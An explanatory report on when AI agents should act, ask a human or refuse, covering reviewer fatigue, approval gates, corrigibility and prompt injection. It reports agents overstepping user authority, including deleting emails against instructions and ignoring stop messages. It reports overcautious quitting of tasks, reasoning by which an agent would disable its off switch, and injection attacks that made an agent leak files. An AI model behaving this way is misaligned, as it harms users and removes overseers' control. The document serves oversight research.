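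*The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) made this point about security warnings in general. Every needless warning uses up attention that users could give to other warnings, and the developer who sends it doesn't bear the loss. The paper discusses taxing the use of attention as one remedy. An agent's developer could similarly set a price on attention, like the budget price λ, and send a prompt only if its value exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time plus that price, which would be $2.40 in the example.

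Attention seems to decline in real work too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents for public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were correct.

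In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission prompts carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The researchers advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only show that the user is tired. If so, an agent that learned from them to stop asking would be relying on the user's least reliable answers.

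If attention is limited, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the reviewer was sent all 125 actions in a test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when she was sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. The simulation involved no real people, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way.

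An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success against a system that asked about most of them, and no chance against one that asked about a quarter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attackers to try to wear reviewers down.

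Fewer prompts don't guarantee that people will read them more carefully, though. In one version of Yan's test, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself, so participants saw only ten prompts, seven of them for actions beyond the task. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, a slightly lower rate than among people who saw all 18 prompts. In another version, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the unneeded actions they were asked about. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, since 88% of those who approved every action themselves let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

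### When reviewers have a backlog

A busy reviewer also costs more to consult, because each new case has to wait and delays the cases behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a system in which a language model answers questions and can pass any of them to a queue of experts. The experts are always right, but every waiting question adds a cost for as long as it waits. The system should escalate if the model's chance of being right is below:

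1 − M(b)/w

This is the escalation threshold 1 − c/w with M(b) in place of c, the fixed cost of a review. M(b) is the full cost of escalating when b questions are already waiting, including the review, the wait and the delay to later questions. As the backlog grows, M(b) rises and the threshold falls.

In their tests, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each question in the queue costs 0.03 per round. One question arrives in every round, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing one. Without a queue, the threshold would be 75%. For the last question of a run, which can't delay any others, the model gives these thresholds:

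| Questions already waiting | Escalate if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

An answer with a 50% chance of being right should go to an expert when no other questions are waiting, but not when four are.

The system must also learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, but it can check an answer only by escalating the question to an expert. If it overestimates the accuracy at one level, it stops escalating those questions and never gets the answers that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that starts with a low estimate of the model's accuracy and raises it as the experts' answers come back.

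They tested it with two small models on runs of 100,000 questions sampled from two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. They measured extra cost relative to an ideal policy that knew the model's true accuracy at each confidence level. One version of the algorithm had the lowest extra cost in all six combinations of model and question set. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts were slow.

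Confidence meant the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. When all 20 agreed on a medical question, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated this share as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best version. On the mathematics problems, where agreement predicted correctness better, the same policy was competitive with the original algorithm.

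Real experts make mistakes, and they make more when they hurry. For a reviewer who is right with probability a, the threshold is a − M(b)/w. A backlog that makes her rush lowers a and raises M(b), so the threshold should fall faster than this model suggests.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Rest may restore a reviewer's attention, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that some of the damage lasts and that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's action, a reviewer has to know the work well and follow what the agent has done so far. But because the agent does the work, she gets less practice and loses track of the details. As a machine does more, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare cases in which she must step in, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983.

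They add that the agents may become harder to oversee. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next review less careful.

The evidence for lost skill comes largely from older kinds of automation and from people using AI for other tasks, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility. If they are right about skill, the 17% catch rate early in a session would decline over the years, and rest would not restore it.

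One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine gives a user results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorize actions while a long plan is under way. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but points out that users rarely study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. A third is that well-aligned agents won't need overseers. The paper answers that nobody has shown such agents to be possible and that current laws require human oversight.

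### Helping the reviewer or replacing her

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies under six headings, each of which would change a different part of what a prompt is worth:

| Remedy | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's | More thought per decision |
| Choice of decisions | The agent groups related actions into one review | Fewer prompts |
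| Monitoring | Managers plant known errors and see who catches them | A measured catch rate |
| Training | The reviewer regularly does the work without AI | Skill that lasts |
| Scheduling | Breaks and rotation between tasks | Restored attention |
| Roles | The reviewer gains nothing from approving | Less pressure to approve |

Scheduling alone can't do enough. If breaks kept the catch rate at its early level of 17%, each catch would still take 16 hours.

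Planted errors might do more, since they make threats less rare, but the evidence from other fields is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only adding short periods with many targets and feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images to breast screening didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance.

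Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which is some support for grouping decisions into one approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, while a plan gives the user more to judge, though it doesn't show the details of later calls.

Companies are replacing human reviewers with automated ones for most actions. In their announcement of automated review for the programming tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason as Anthropic: people stop reading approval prompts carefully once they have seen enough of them.

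Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. People approving each action would spend 278 hours and, at the testers' average rate, stop about 14 of the dangerous ones. The automated check would stop 89. It would also block about 400 safe actions if it wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, as Anthropic found an earlier version did.

A person could also review the actions that the check allows, but she would catch very few dangerous ones. About 99,500 actions would reach her, 11 of them dangerous. The testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. At that rate, she would spend nearly 490 hours reviewing for each dangerous action she stopped.

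She could instead review the 489 actions that the check blocks, which would take less than an hour and a half. This would let safe actions through, but it wouldn't stop any additional dangerous ones. If she were as accurate as the game's players, she would wrongly release about 30 of the 89 dangerous actions, leaving about 59 stopped. She should therefore be able to overrule the check only where she is more reliable than it is, or where a mistake would do little harm.

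Replacing the reviewer also worsens the problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe, because a person who sees few decisions gets little practice. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the user has to take over when the agent is performing worst. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Training and regular practice matter most for these reviewers, because they make few decisions and a wrong one can cause serious harm.

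## Which actions should go to a person or be refused whatever the estimate says?

A check on an agent's actions can let each one run, ask a person about it, or refuse it. Refusal matters because an action can be too risky even to put before a reviewer who may approve it without reading it.

### Execute, ask or refuse

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting. The program could leave her alone, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option's expected utility is an average of two outcomes:

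p × (utility if she wants the service) + (1 − p) × (utility if she doesn't)

Plotted against p, each option is a straight line. Opening the calendar is best when p is close to 1, and leaving the user alone is best when p is close to 0. Asking is never a very bad choice, so its line can be the highest in the middle, though not at either end. In that case, one threshold separates doing nothing from asking, and another separates asking from acting. These thresholds change with the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar is more of a nuisance, so the program should be surer before it opens one.

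For a risky action, let p be the probability that it is harmful. Suppose a good action gains $20, a harmful one loses $1,000, and refusing gains nothing. Asking costs $1 of a reviewer's time. She stops 80% of harmful actions but also blocks 2% of good ones by mistake. Write G for the gain, H for the loss, c for the cost of asking, k for the catch rate and f for the share of good actions she blocks. Asking is better than executing if:

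k × p × H > c + f × (1 − p) × G

This is the test for a permission prompt again, with the cost of the good actions she blocks written out separately. Asking is better than refusing if:

(1 − f) × (1 − p) × G > c + (1 − k) × p × H

The left side is the gain from the good actions she approves, and the right side is her time plus the harm she lets through. With these numbers, the first inequality holds when p is above about 0.2% and the second when p is below about 8.5%, so the system should ask when p is between those two values.

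The professional testers who faced a planted dangerous command stopped only 13.6% of them. At that catch rate, asking is best only when p is between about 1.0% and 2.1%. The table gives the expected result of each option:

| Probability of harm | Execute | Ask, 80% catch rate | Ask, 13.6% catch rate | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $18.98 | $18.38 | $17.72 | $0 |
| 1.5% | $4.70 | $15.31 | $5.35 | $0 |
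| 5% | −$31.00 | $7.62 | −$25.58 | $0 |
| 15% | −$133.00 | −$14.34 | −$113.94 | $0 |

When a reviewer is inattentive, the range of risks the system should ask her about shrinks at both ends. The system should run an action with a 0.5% chance of harm without asking, because she would prevent too little harm to justify her time and her mistakes. It should refuse an action with a 5% chance of harm, although it should ask a careful reviewer about the same action. If the catch rate is below 7.1%, asking is never the best option. The testers' rate was about 5% after 50 prompts, so by then a system with these costs should have executed or refused every action without asking.

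When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. An agent can likewise take a less drastic action than it had planned, such as moving files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them. If this cuts the possible loss from $1,000 to $50, the agent can act without asking as long as the chance of harm is no more than 3.5%.

### The gate in Claude Code

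Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, sorts actions by kind into three tiers before it estimates the risk of any.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers and runs those in the first two immediately. The first tier contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends any advance approval broad enough to cover arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise run unchecked. The second tier contains edits to files inside the project's folder, because the user can review and undo them later. A separate model judges actions in the third tier, which contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

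It does so in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it looks at the same material again and reasons at length before it blocks or releases the action. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
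|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The sample has only 52 overreaching actions, so the 17% miss rate is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then for every 1,000 actions the second stage avoids about 81 needless blocks and lets through about 0.1 more dangerous actions. This is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does less than about 780 times as much damage as a needless block. According to Anthropic, the agent usually has to retry once after a needless block, so the quick first stage alone would be the better rule for an action that could destroy a company's live database.

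When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user hears about it only after repeated blocks, and if no user is present, as when a script runs Claude Code, the run ends instead. Auto mode therefore executes or refuses nearly every action without asking, which the calculation for an inattentive reviewer also favors. Refusing also loses less here than in the example, where it loses the whole $20, because the agent can often reach the same goal another way.

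### A guard with three options

Auto mode's model can only allow an action or block it. In July 2026, *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presented a small model that chooses whether to allow an action, ask a person or refuse. It is meant to ask when an action is acceptable in itself but its purpose or target is unclear, and to refuse when the action would be unacceptable whatever the user wanted.

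To train it, the researchers ran agents on real office programs, including a password manager and a medical records system filled with invented data. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. Adding steps from public tests brought the total to 9,203 examples.

Safety Sentry gives each option a probability. It refuses if refusal is at least as probable as each of the other two. Otherwise it compares only the remaining two options, and executes if:

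P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)) ≥ τ

A developer can raise τ to make the system ask more often, without retraining it or changing any refusal. The table compares Safety Sentry with larger models that received only written instructions. The last two columns give the share of actions each model should have run but asked about, and the share it should have asked about but ran.

| Model | Right decisions | Refused when it should | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
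|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91% | 93% | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 82% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 52% | 8% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 61% | 4% | 58% |

Part of this lead comes from Safety Sentry having learned its labellers' conventions from thousands of examples, while the other models had none. On an email program left out of its training, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 percentage points to less than five, and it asked about 16% of the actions it should have run without asking.

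The researchers suggest different thresholds for different programs, such as 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. They chose these values to minimize the sum of the two error rates, so the values don't reflect how bad each kind of error is. If the probabilities are calibrated, 0.78 is the right threshold when running an action that needed approval is 3.5 times as bad as asking needlessly. For a password manager, the true ratio is probably far higher.

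The refusal rule also ignores the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose the model gives "execute" 45%, "refuse" 40% and "ask" 15%. Refusal isn't the most probable option, so the rule drops it. "Execute" then has 75% of the remaining probability, which is above the 68% threshold used for the results in the table. The action runs despite a 40% chance that no user could have made it acceptable. Such cases may be rare, but a developer who wants refusal to work as a safety floor should also have the agent refuse whenever the probability of "refuse" exceeds a set limit.

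### Telling an agent that it may quit

A developer can also put the rule into the agent's instructions. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this on 12 models with 144 vague requests involving simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. One version of the prompt mentioned that the agent could quit at any time, and a stricter version required it to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely.

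Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Just mentioning the option to quit raised the safety score by 0.17 on average. The strict instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22.

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks and stayed about as helpful as it was without the option to quit. One reason is that its helpfulness score had little room to fall. The score was only 1.05 without that option, because the simulator created conditions in which agents were likely to fail. An agent that quit could also explain what it needed to know, which is useful to the person who made the request. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much quitting would reduce helpfulness in routine work. GPT-5, which was already the safest and most helpful of the 12 models,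 quit 12% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.78 to 2.11.

Hardly any action is certain to have no bad consequences, so an agent that took the strict instruction literally would do almost nothing. Each model therefore has to decide how much risk is enough to quit. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the strict instruction, and its safety score fell slightly.

### Do destructive tools actually reach a person?

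All these gates assume that something stops a dangerous call and applies the rule to it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) checked whether this happens with the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects agents to tools. Either the host (the application that runs the agent) or the server that supplies the tool could ask the user for approval.

The researchers read the source code of both the servers and the applications. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step in the server, and 16 of 25 open-source applications had no approval step by default. When the researchers paired each destructive tool in their sample with each application, they found that in 60.7% of the pairs the call would run without a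 person's approval or any other check.

Servers and hosts often rely on each other to ask the user for confirmation. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation because its developer expects the host to ask. Other servers try to ask, but they can reach the user only through the host, and many hosts don't pass the question on. The researchers found 168 destructive tools that try to ask by default. If the host can't pass the question on, 38 of these refuse to run, 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation that the model can supply, as models did in live tests.

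The 60.7% figure counts every pairing equally, however many people use the application. It falls to 47.5% when the researchers add seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, whose behaviour they took from documentation. They also measured default settings, which a careful developer can change.

If every host asked about every tool except those labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share of unapproved pairs would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But most of the extra prompts would be unnecessary. Among tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs that trigger a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Reviewers stop fewer dangerous actions the more prompts they answer, so this rule would send more calls to a person but make each person less likely to stop a bad one. A host could avoid some of this by sending unlabelled tools to an automated check first.

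### Why a confident guess isn't consent

Asking for permission can matter even when the answer is unlikely to change what the agent does, so the value of information, the only reason for asking considered so far, doesn't account for it. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its user would let it delete 40 old newsletters. Her answer would almost never change the decision, so it has almost no value as information. But if the agent deletes them without asking, she may object even though she would have said yes.

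She objects because the mailbox is hers and so was the decision about it. She may also have to answer to others for what the agent does in her name. And now that she knows the agent acts on its own guesses, she has to watch it more closely. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from American agency law, which defines an agent as someone who acts on another person's behalf and subject to that person's control. An agent that acts without authority meets only the first half of that definition, even if it correctly predicts what its principal would want.

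A designer could try to put a price on this. Let d be the damage from acting without permission, even when the user would have agreed. If p is the probability that she would agree, w is the cost of doing something she would have rejected, and c is the cost of asking, the agent should ask if:

p < 1 − (c − d)/w

When d is zero, this is the ordinary escalation threshold. With a $1 question and a $100 mistake, the agent should ask if it is less than 99% sure. When d is $1 or more, it should ask however sure it is, because confidence doesn't reduce d. This still allows a large enough gain to outweigh the lack of permission. On a stricter view, the calculation should include only actions the user has authorized.

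Neither view requires the agent to ask about every step. Someone who tells an agent to book a flight has also authorized it to open the airline's website. The agent should therefore still estimate the probability that the user's instruction already covers the action, which is different from the probability that the user would agree if asked. A person can also give permission in advance. For example, a user of Safety Sentry can record that certain routine changes need no confirmation.

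Models have trouble applying such standing permissions. Chen and colleagues built pairs of cases that were identical except that one included a note about the user's wishes, which changed the right decision. GPT-5.5 was right in 70% of cases without the note and 52% of cases with it. Safety Sentry, which was trained on such notes, was right in 88% and 87%, respectively.

The automated check in Claude Code makes a related mistake. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code submission hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the submission's history. In an incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job might have belonged to someone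 else, in which case the user couldn't have given permission to delete it anyway.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and built 286 tasks from them. Each task has a list of actions that would exceed the user's authority. In one, an agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there under the user's name. The agent's tools could carry out the forbidden actions, and a simulated user answered if the agent asked.

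The tests covered four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three kinds of agent software at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates for each combination ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was 19.1%, and a test that scores only task completion would have counted the runs with violations as successes.

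Every task came from a known failure or a variation on one, so the rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. The rates may also be too low for these tasks, since the researchers counted only the actions on each list.

Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% of matched runs when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that respected permission only to avoid harm should have shown a larger gap. More reasoning made no overall difference either. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

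Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the kind of work. The difference doesn't prove that asking kept the agents within their authority, because the agents decided when to ask and may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see.

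An explicit instruction to wait for approval may not stop an agent from acting. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, it started deleting emails, apparently because the instruction was lost when the agent compressed its growing record of the conversation. It also ignored her messages telling it to stop. Email software that blocked deletions until she approved them would not have depended on the agent's memory.

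### Will an agent's own calculation make it defer?

An agent whose rules can drop out of its memory would be safer if it had its own reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent would have such a reason. In their model, a robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to a human, U. Its goal is to do what is best for her. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she lets it continue when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative.

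Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of the action. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because she removes every bad outcome. The robot therefore gains this much by waiting:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of the information in the human's decision, so it can't be negative. It is positive whenever U could be either good or bad by the robot's estimate.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 and waiting for the person is worth 9, so the robot gains 5 by leaving its off switch alone. If it is 99.9% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.94 and waiting is worth 9.99, a gain of only 0.05. If asking loses more than that, for example through a short delay, the robot does better by bypassing the person.

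The result assumes that she always decides correctly. If she instead stops 13.6% of bad actions and 2% of good ones, the robot's gain from waiting at 90% confidence falls from 5 to 0.5. Above about 97% confidence, the gain is negative, so the robot would do better to disable its off switch even if asking were free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

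They derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × (her responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

Her responsiveness is how much more likely she is, on average, to let an action continue as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. So the robot has more reason to defer when it is less certain and when her decisions depend more on how good the action really is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a robot with no uncertainty will not defer to people who sometimes decide badly.

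Making the robot doubt everything wouldn't fix this, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants will ask when it should act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

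Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot's reason to defer depends on its beliefs being sound. Suppose a programming error leads the robot to give zero probability to the outcome worth −50. It then calculates that waiting is worth exactly as much as acting, so any disadvantage to waiting leads it to act. This is when the person would most need the off switch, because the robot is wrong about what she wants. Carey argues that shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correct working of one small module that engineers can verify.

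*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is desirable or a defect in a robot. The argument for ignoring it is that obeying makes the person worse off if she is often wrong and the robot's beliefs are good. But a robot with bad beliefs would also conclude that it should ignore the command, and neither the robot nor an observer may be able to tell the two cases apart.

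Others look for a mechanism that doesn't rely on uncertainty. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends experiments with such alternatives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of problems, an agent that maximizes a single total of rewards can't meet all five of the usual conditions for accepting correction. It proposes ranking separate rewards in a strict order, so that the agent pursues its task only through options that satisfy the higher-ranked safety rewards. The agent then doesn't have to expect a benefit from deferring, but the designers still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

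### Fixed rules or priced harms?

Companies have begun to write strict rankings of this kind into their plans for models. In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

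Under Microsoft's draft, if an approval step fails at night while a customer is waiting for an urgent refund, the agent should leave the refund unpaid. An agent that weighs harms against benefits might instead calculate that paying her is worth the small risk.

The case for pricing is that a fixed rule also implies a price, even if nobody has calculated it. Suppose a rule sends every deletion to a person at $1 per review, one deletion in 100,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the harmful ones. The reviews then cost about $735,000 for each harmful deletion stopped. The rule is reasonable for a hospital's records but wasteful for temporary files. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize guards that treat whole categories of action alike, so that writing to a scratch file triggers the same response as erasing a home folder.

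A strict ranking is also hard to apply as written. Many actions slightly affect human control, and an agent that always put control first would let even the smallest effect outweigh every other consideration. In practice, the rule needs a cut-off for how large an effect must be to count, and somebody has to estimate whether an action passes it.

The case for fixed rules is strongest where the estimates are least reliable. If the loss in the example at the start of this section rises from $1,000 to $1 million and the catch rate stays at 80%, the system should ask a person when the chance of harm is above about 1.75 in a million, and refuse when it is above about 93 in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a kind of action falls below the first threshold, a developer would need about 1.7 million trials without any harm. Current models can misjudge their accuracy by tens of percentage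 points, so an agent's stated probability can't be trusted when the thresholds are this small.

The problem gets worse when an agent compares many plans, because if its estimates contain errors, it will tend to pick a plan whose risk it has underestimated. A fixed rule doesn't depend on that estimate. Users and auditors can know in advance what the rule will do, whereas a decision based on the estimate may change with the wording of a prompt.

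But a fixed rule works only if the system recognizes the actions it covers, and recognition can fail too. Safety Sentry failed to refuse about 7% of the actions it should have refused, and instead ran them or asked a person. Yao and colleagues found that if hosts skipped the prompt only for tools labelled read-only or non-destructive, 5.4% of pairs would still run unapproved, because some destructive tools are mislabelled this way. A rule replaces an estimate of harm with a judgement about the kind of action. This helps when ordinary code can make the judgement, as with "this command deletes a live database", but much less when a language model has to decide whether an action "undermines human control".

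This suggests using fixed rules for a limited set of actions and the estimate for the rest. However confident the agent is, a person should decide when the decision belongs to her and her instructions don't cover it. A person should also decide on irreversible actions whose possible loss is so large that nobody can measure the relevant probabilities. The agent should refuse when approval is needed and nobody is there to give it, or when no one it can reach has the authority to approve, such as when a user asks it to delete a colleague's work. It should also refuse to switch off monitoring or approval steps, since every other rule relies on them.

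Asking a person to approve an action does little to prevent the largest losses if they don't read the prompt. With $1 million at stake and a 13.6% catch rate, asking is the best option only if the chance of harm is between about 10 and 22 in a million. Above that, the system should refuse. Careless approval is also poor evidence of consent. A rule that requires a human decision on such actions needs a reviewer who sees few of them, has time to investigate each one, and can find out what the action would do.

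## How does the rule change when a tool's output may be hostile?

Most gates, including Claude Code's auto mode, let an agent read files without approval, because reading changes nothing. But a file or web page may contain a prompt injection, and an agent that follows it can do harm with its next call. Reading can therefore leave the user worse off on average, even when it is free.

According to Good's theorem, free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility. The theorem assumes that the reasoner treats information only as evidence. If a web page contains an order to email the customer list to a stranger, such a reasoner would probably conclude that the page is hostile, but a language model may follow the order and send the list.

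### The missing term

To allow for this, the rule needs one more term:

net value = value of information − cost − (q × s × H)

Here q is the chance that the content contains an injection, s is the chance that the injection succeeds, and H is the harm that the agent's permissions allow.

Suppose a web page is worth $3 to an agent and costs $0.05 to fetch. One in 1,000 such pages contains an injection, and a hijacked agent could do $10,000 of harm.

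| Chance that an injection succeeds | Possible harm | Expected harm | Net value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.03% | $10,000 | $1.90 | $1.05 |
| 5.83% | $10,000 | $0.58 | $2.37 |
| 19.03% | $50 | $0.01 | $2.94 |

The two success rates come from a test of optimised attacks, and the other numbers are invented. Many real injections are probably cruder and succeed less often.

The agent should read the page in all three cases. But if the page were worth only $1, reading it at the highest attack success rate and the full $10,000 of possible harm would lose $0.90 on average, even if the call were free.

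The result is very sensitive to q, which nobody knows precisely. In the first row, the page is worth reading only if no more than about 0.16% of such pages contain an injection. If the possible harm were cut to $50, it would be worth reading even if 30% of them did. The three factors also aren't independent, since attackers have more reason to target an agent that can move $10,000 than one that can move $50.

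A developer has the most control over H. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that if passwords and other credentials never enter the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent runs, the agent can't leak them, even if it has read hostile text. A sandbox also demands less of the user's attention. When Anthropic gave Claude Code one that restricted its access to files and the network, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could do more without asking.

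Permissions can allow more harm than they seem to. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox worked as designed, but the developers had thought of the address as a safe destination, and approving it also allowed everything the agent could do there.

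### How often do attacks succeed?

The success rates in the example come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, and ran on versions available in July 2026. It covered Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. In a real setting, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or fraud. Anthropic reported these results:

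| Model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models (average) | All permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all these attacks even without auto mode, so the test is a weak measure of how much auto mode adds. For Codex, automated review cut the attacks' success rate by more than two-thirds.

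If the 720 attempts were independent, seeing no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But each scenario was repeated ten times, and if repeats of a scenario tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 independent attempts and the limit is about 4%. At these limits, the expected harm in the web page example is 4 to 41 cents.

Anthropic did not see the scenarios in advance, but Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attackers who could practise against the newer models might do better. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

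In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions hidden in content the agent processed had an average success rate of 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rate was about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. OpenAI and Trajectory Labs used different attacks, so their figures can't show which test was harder.

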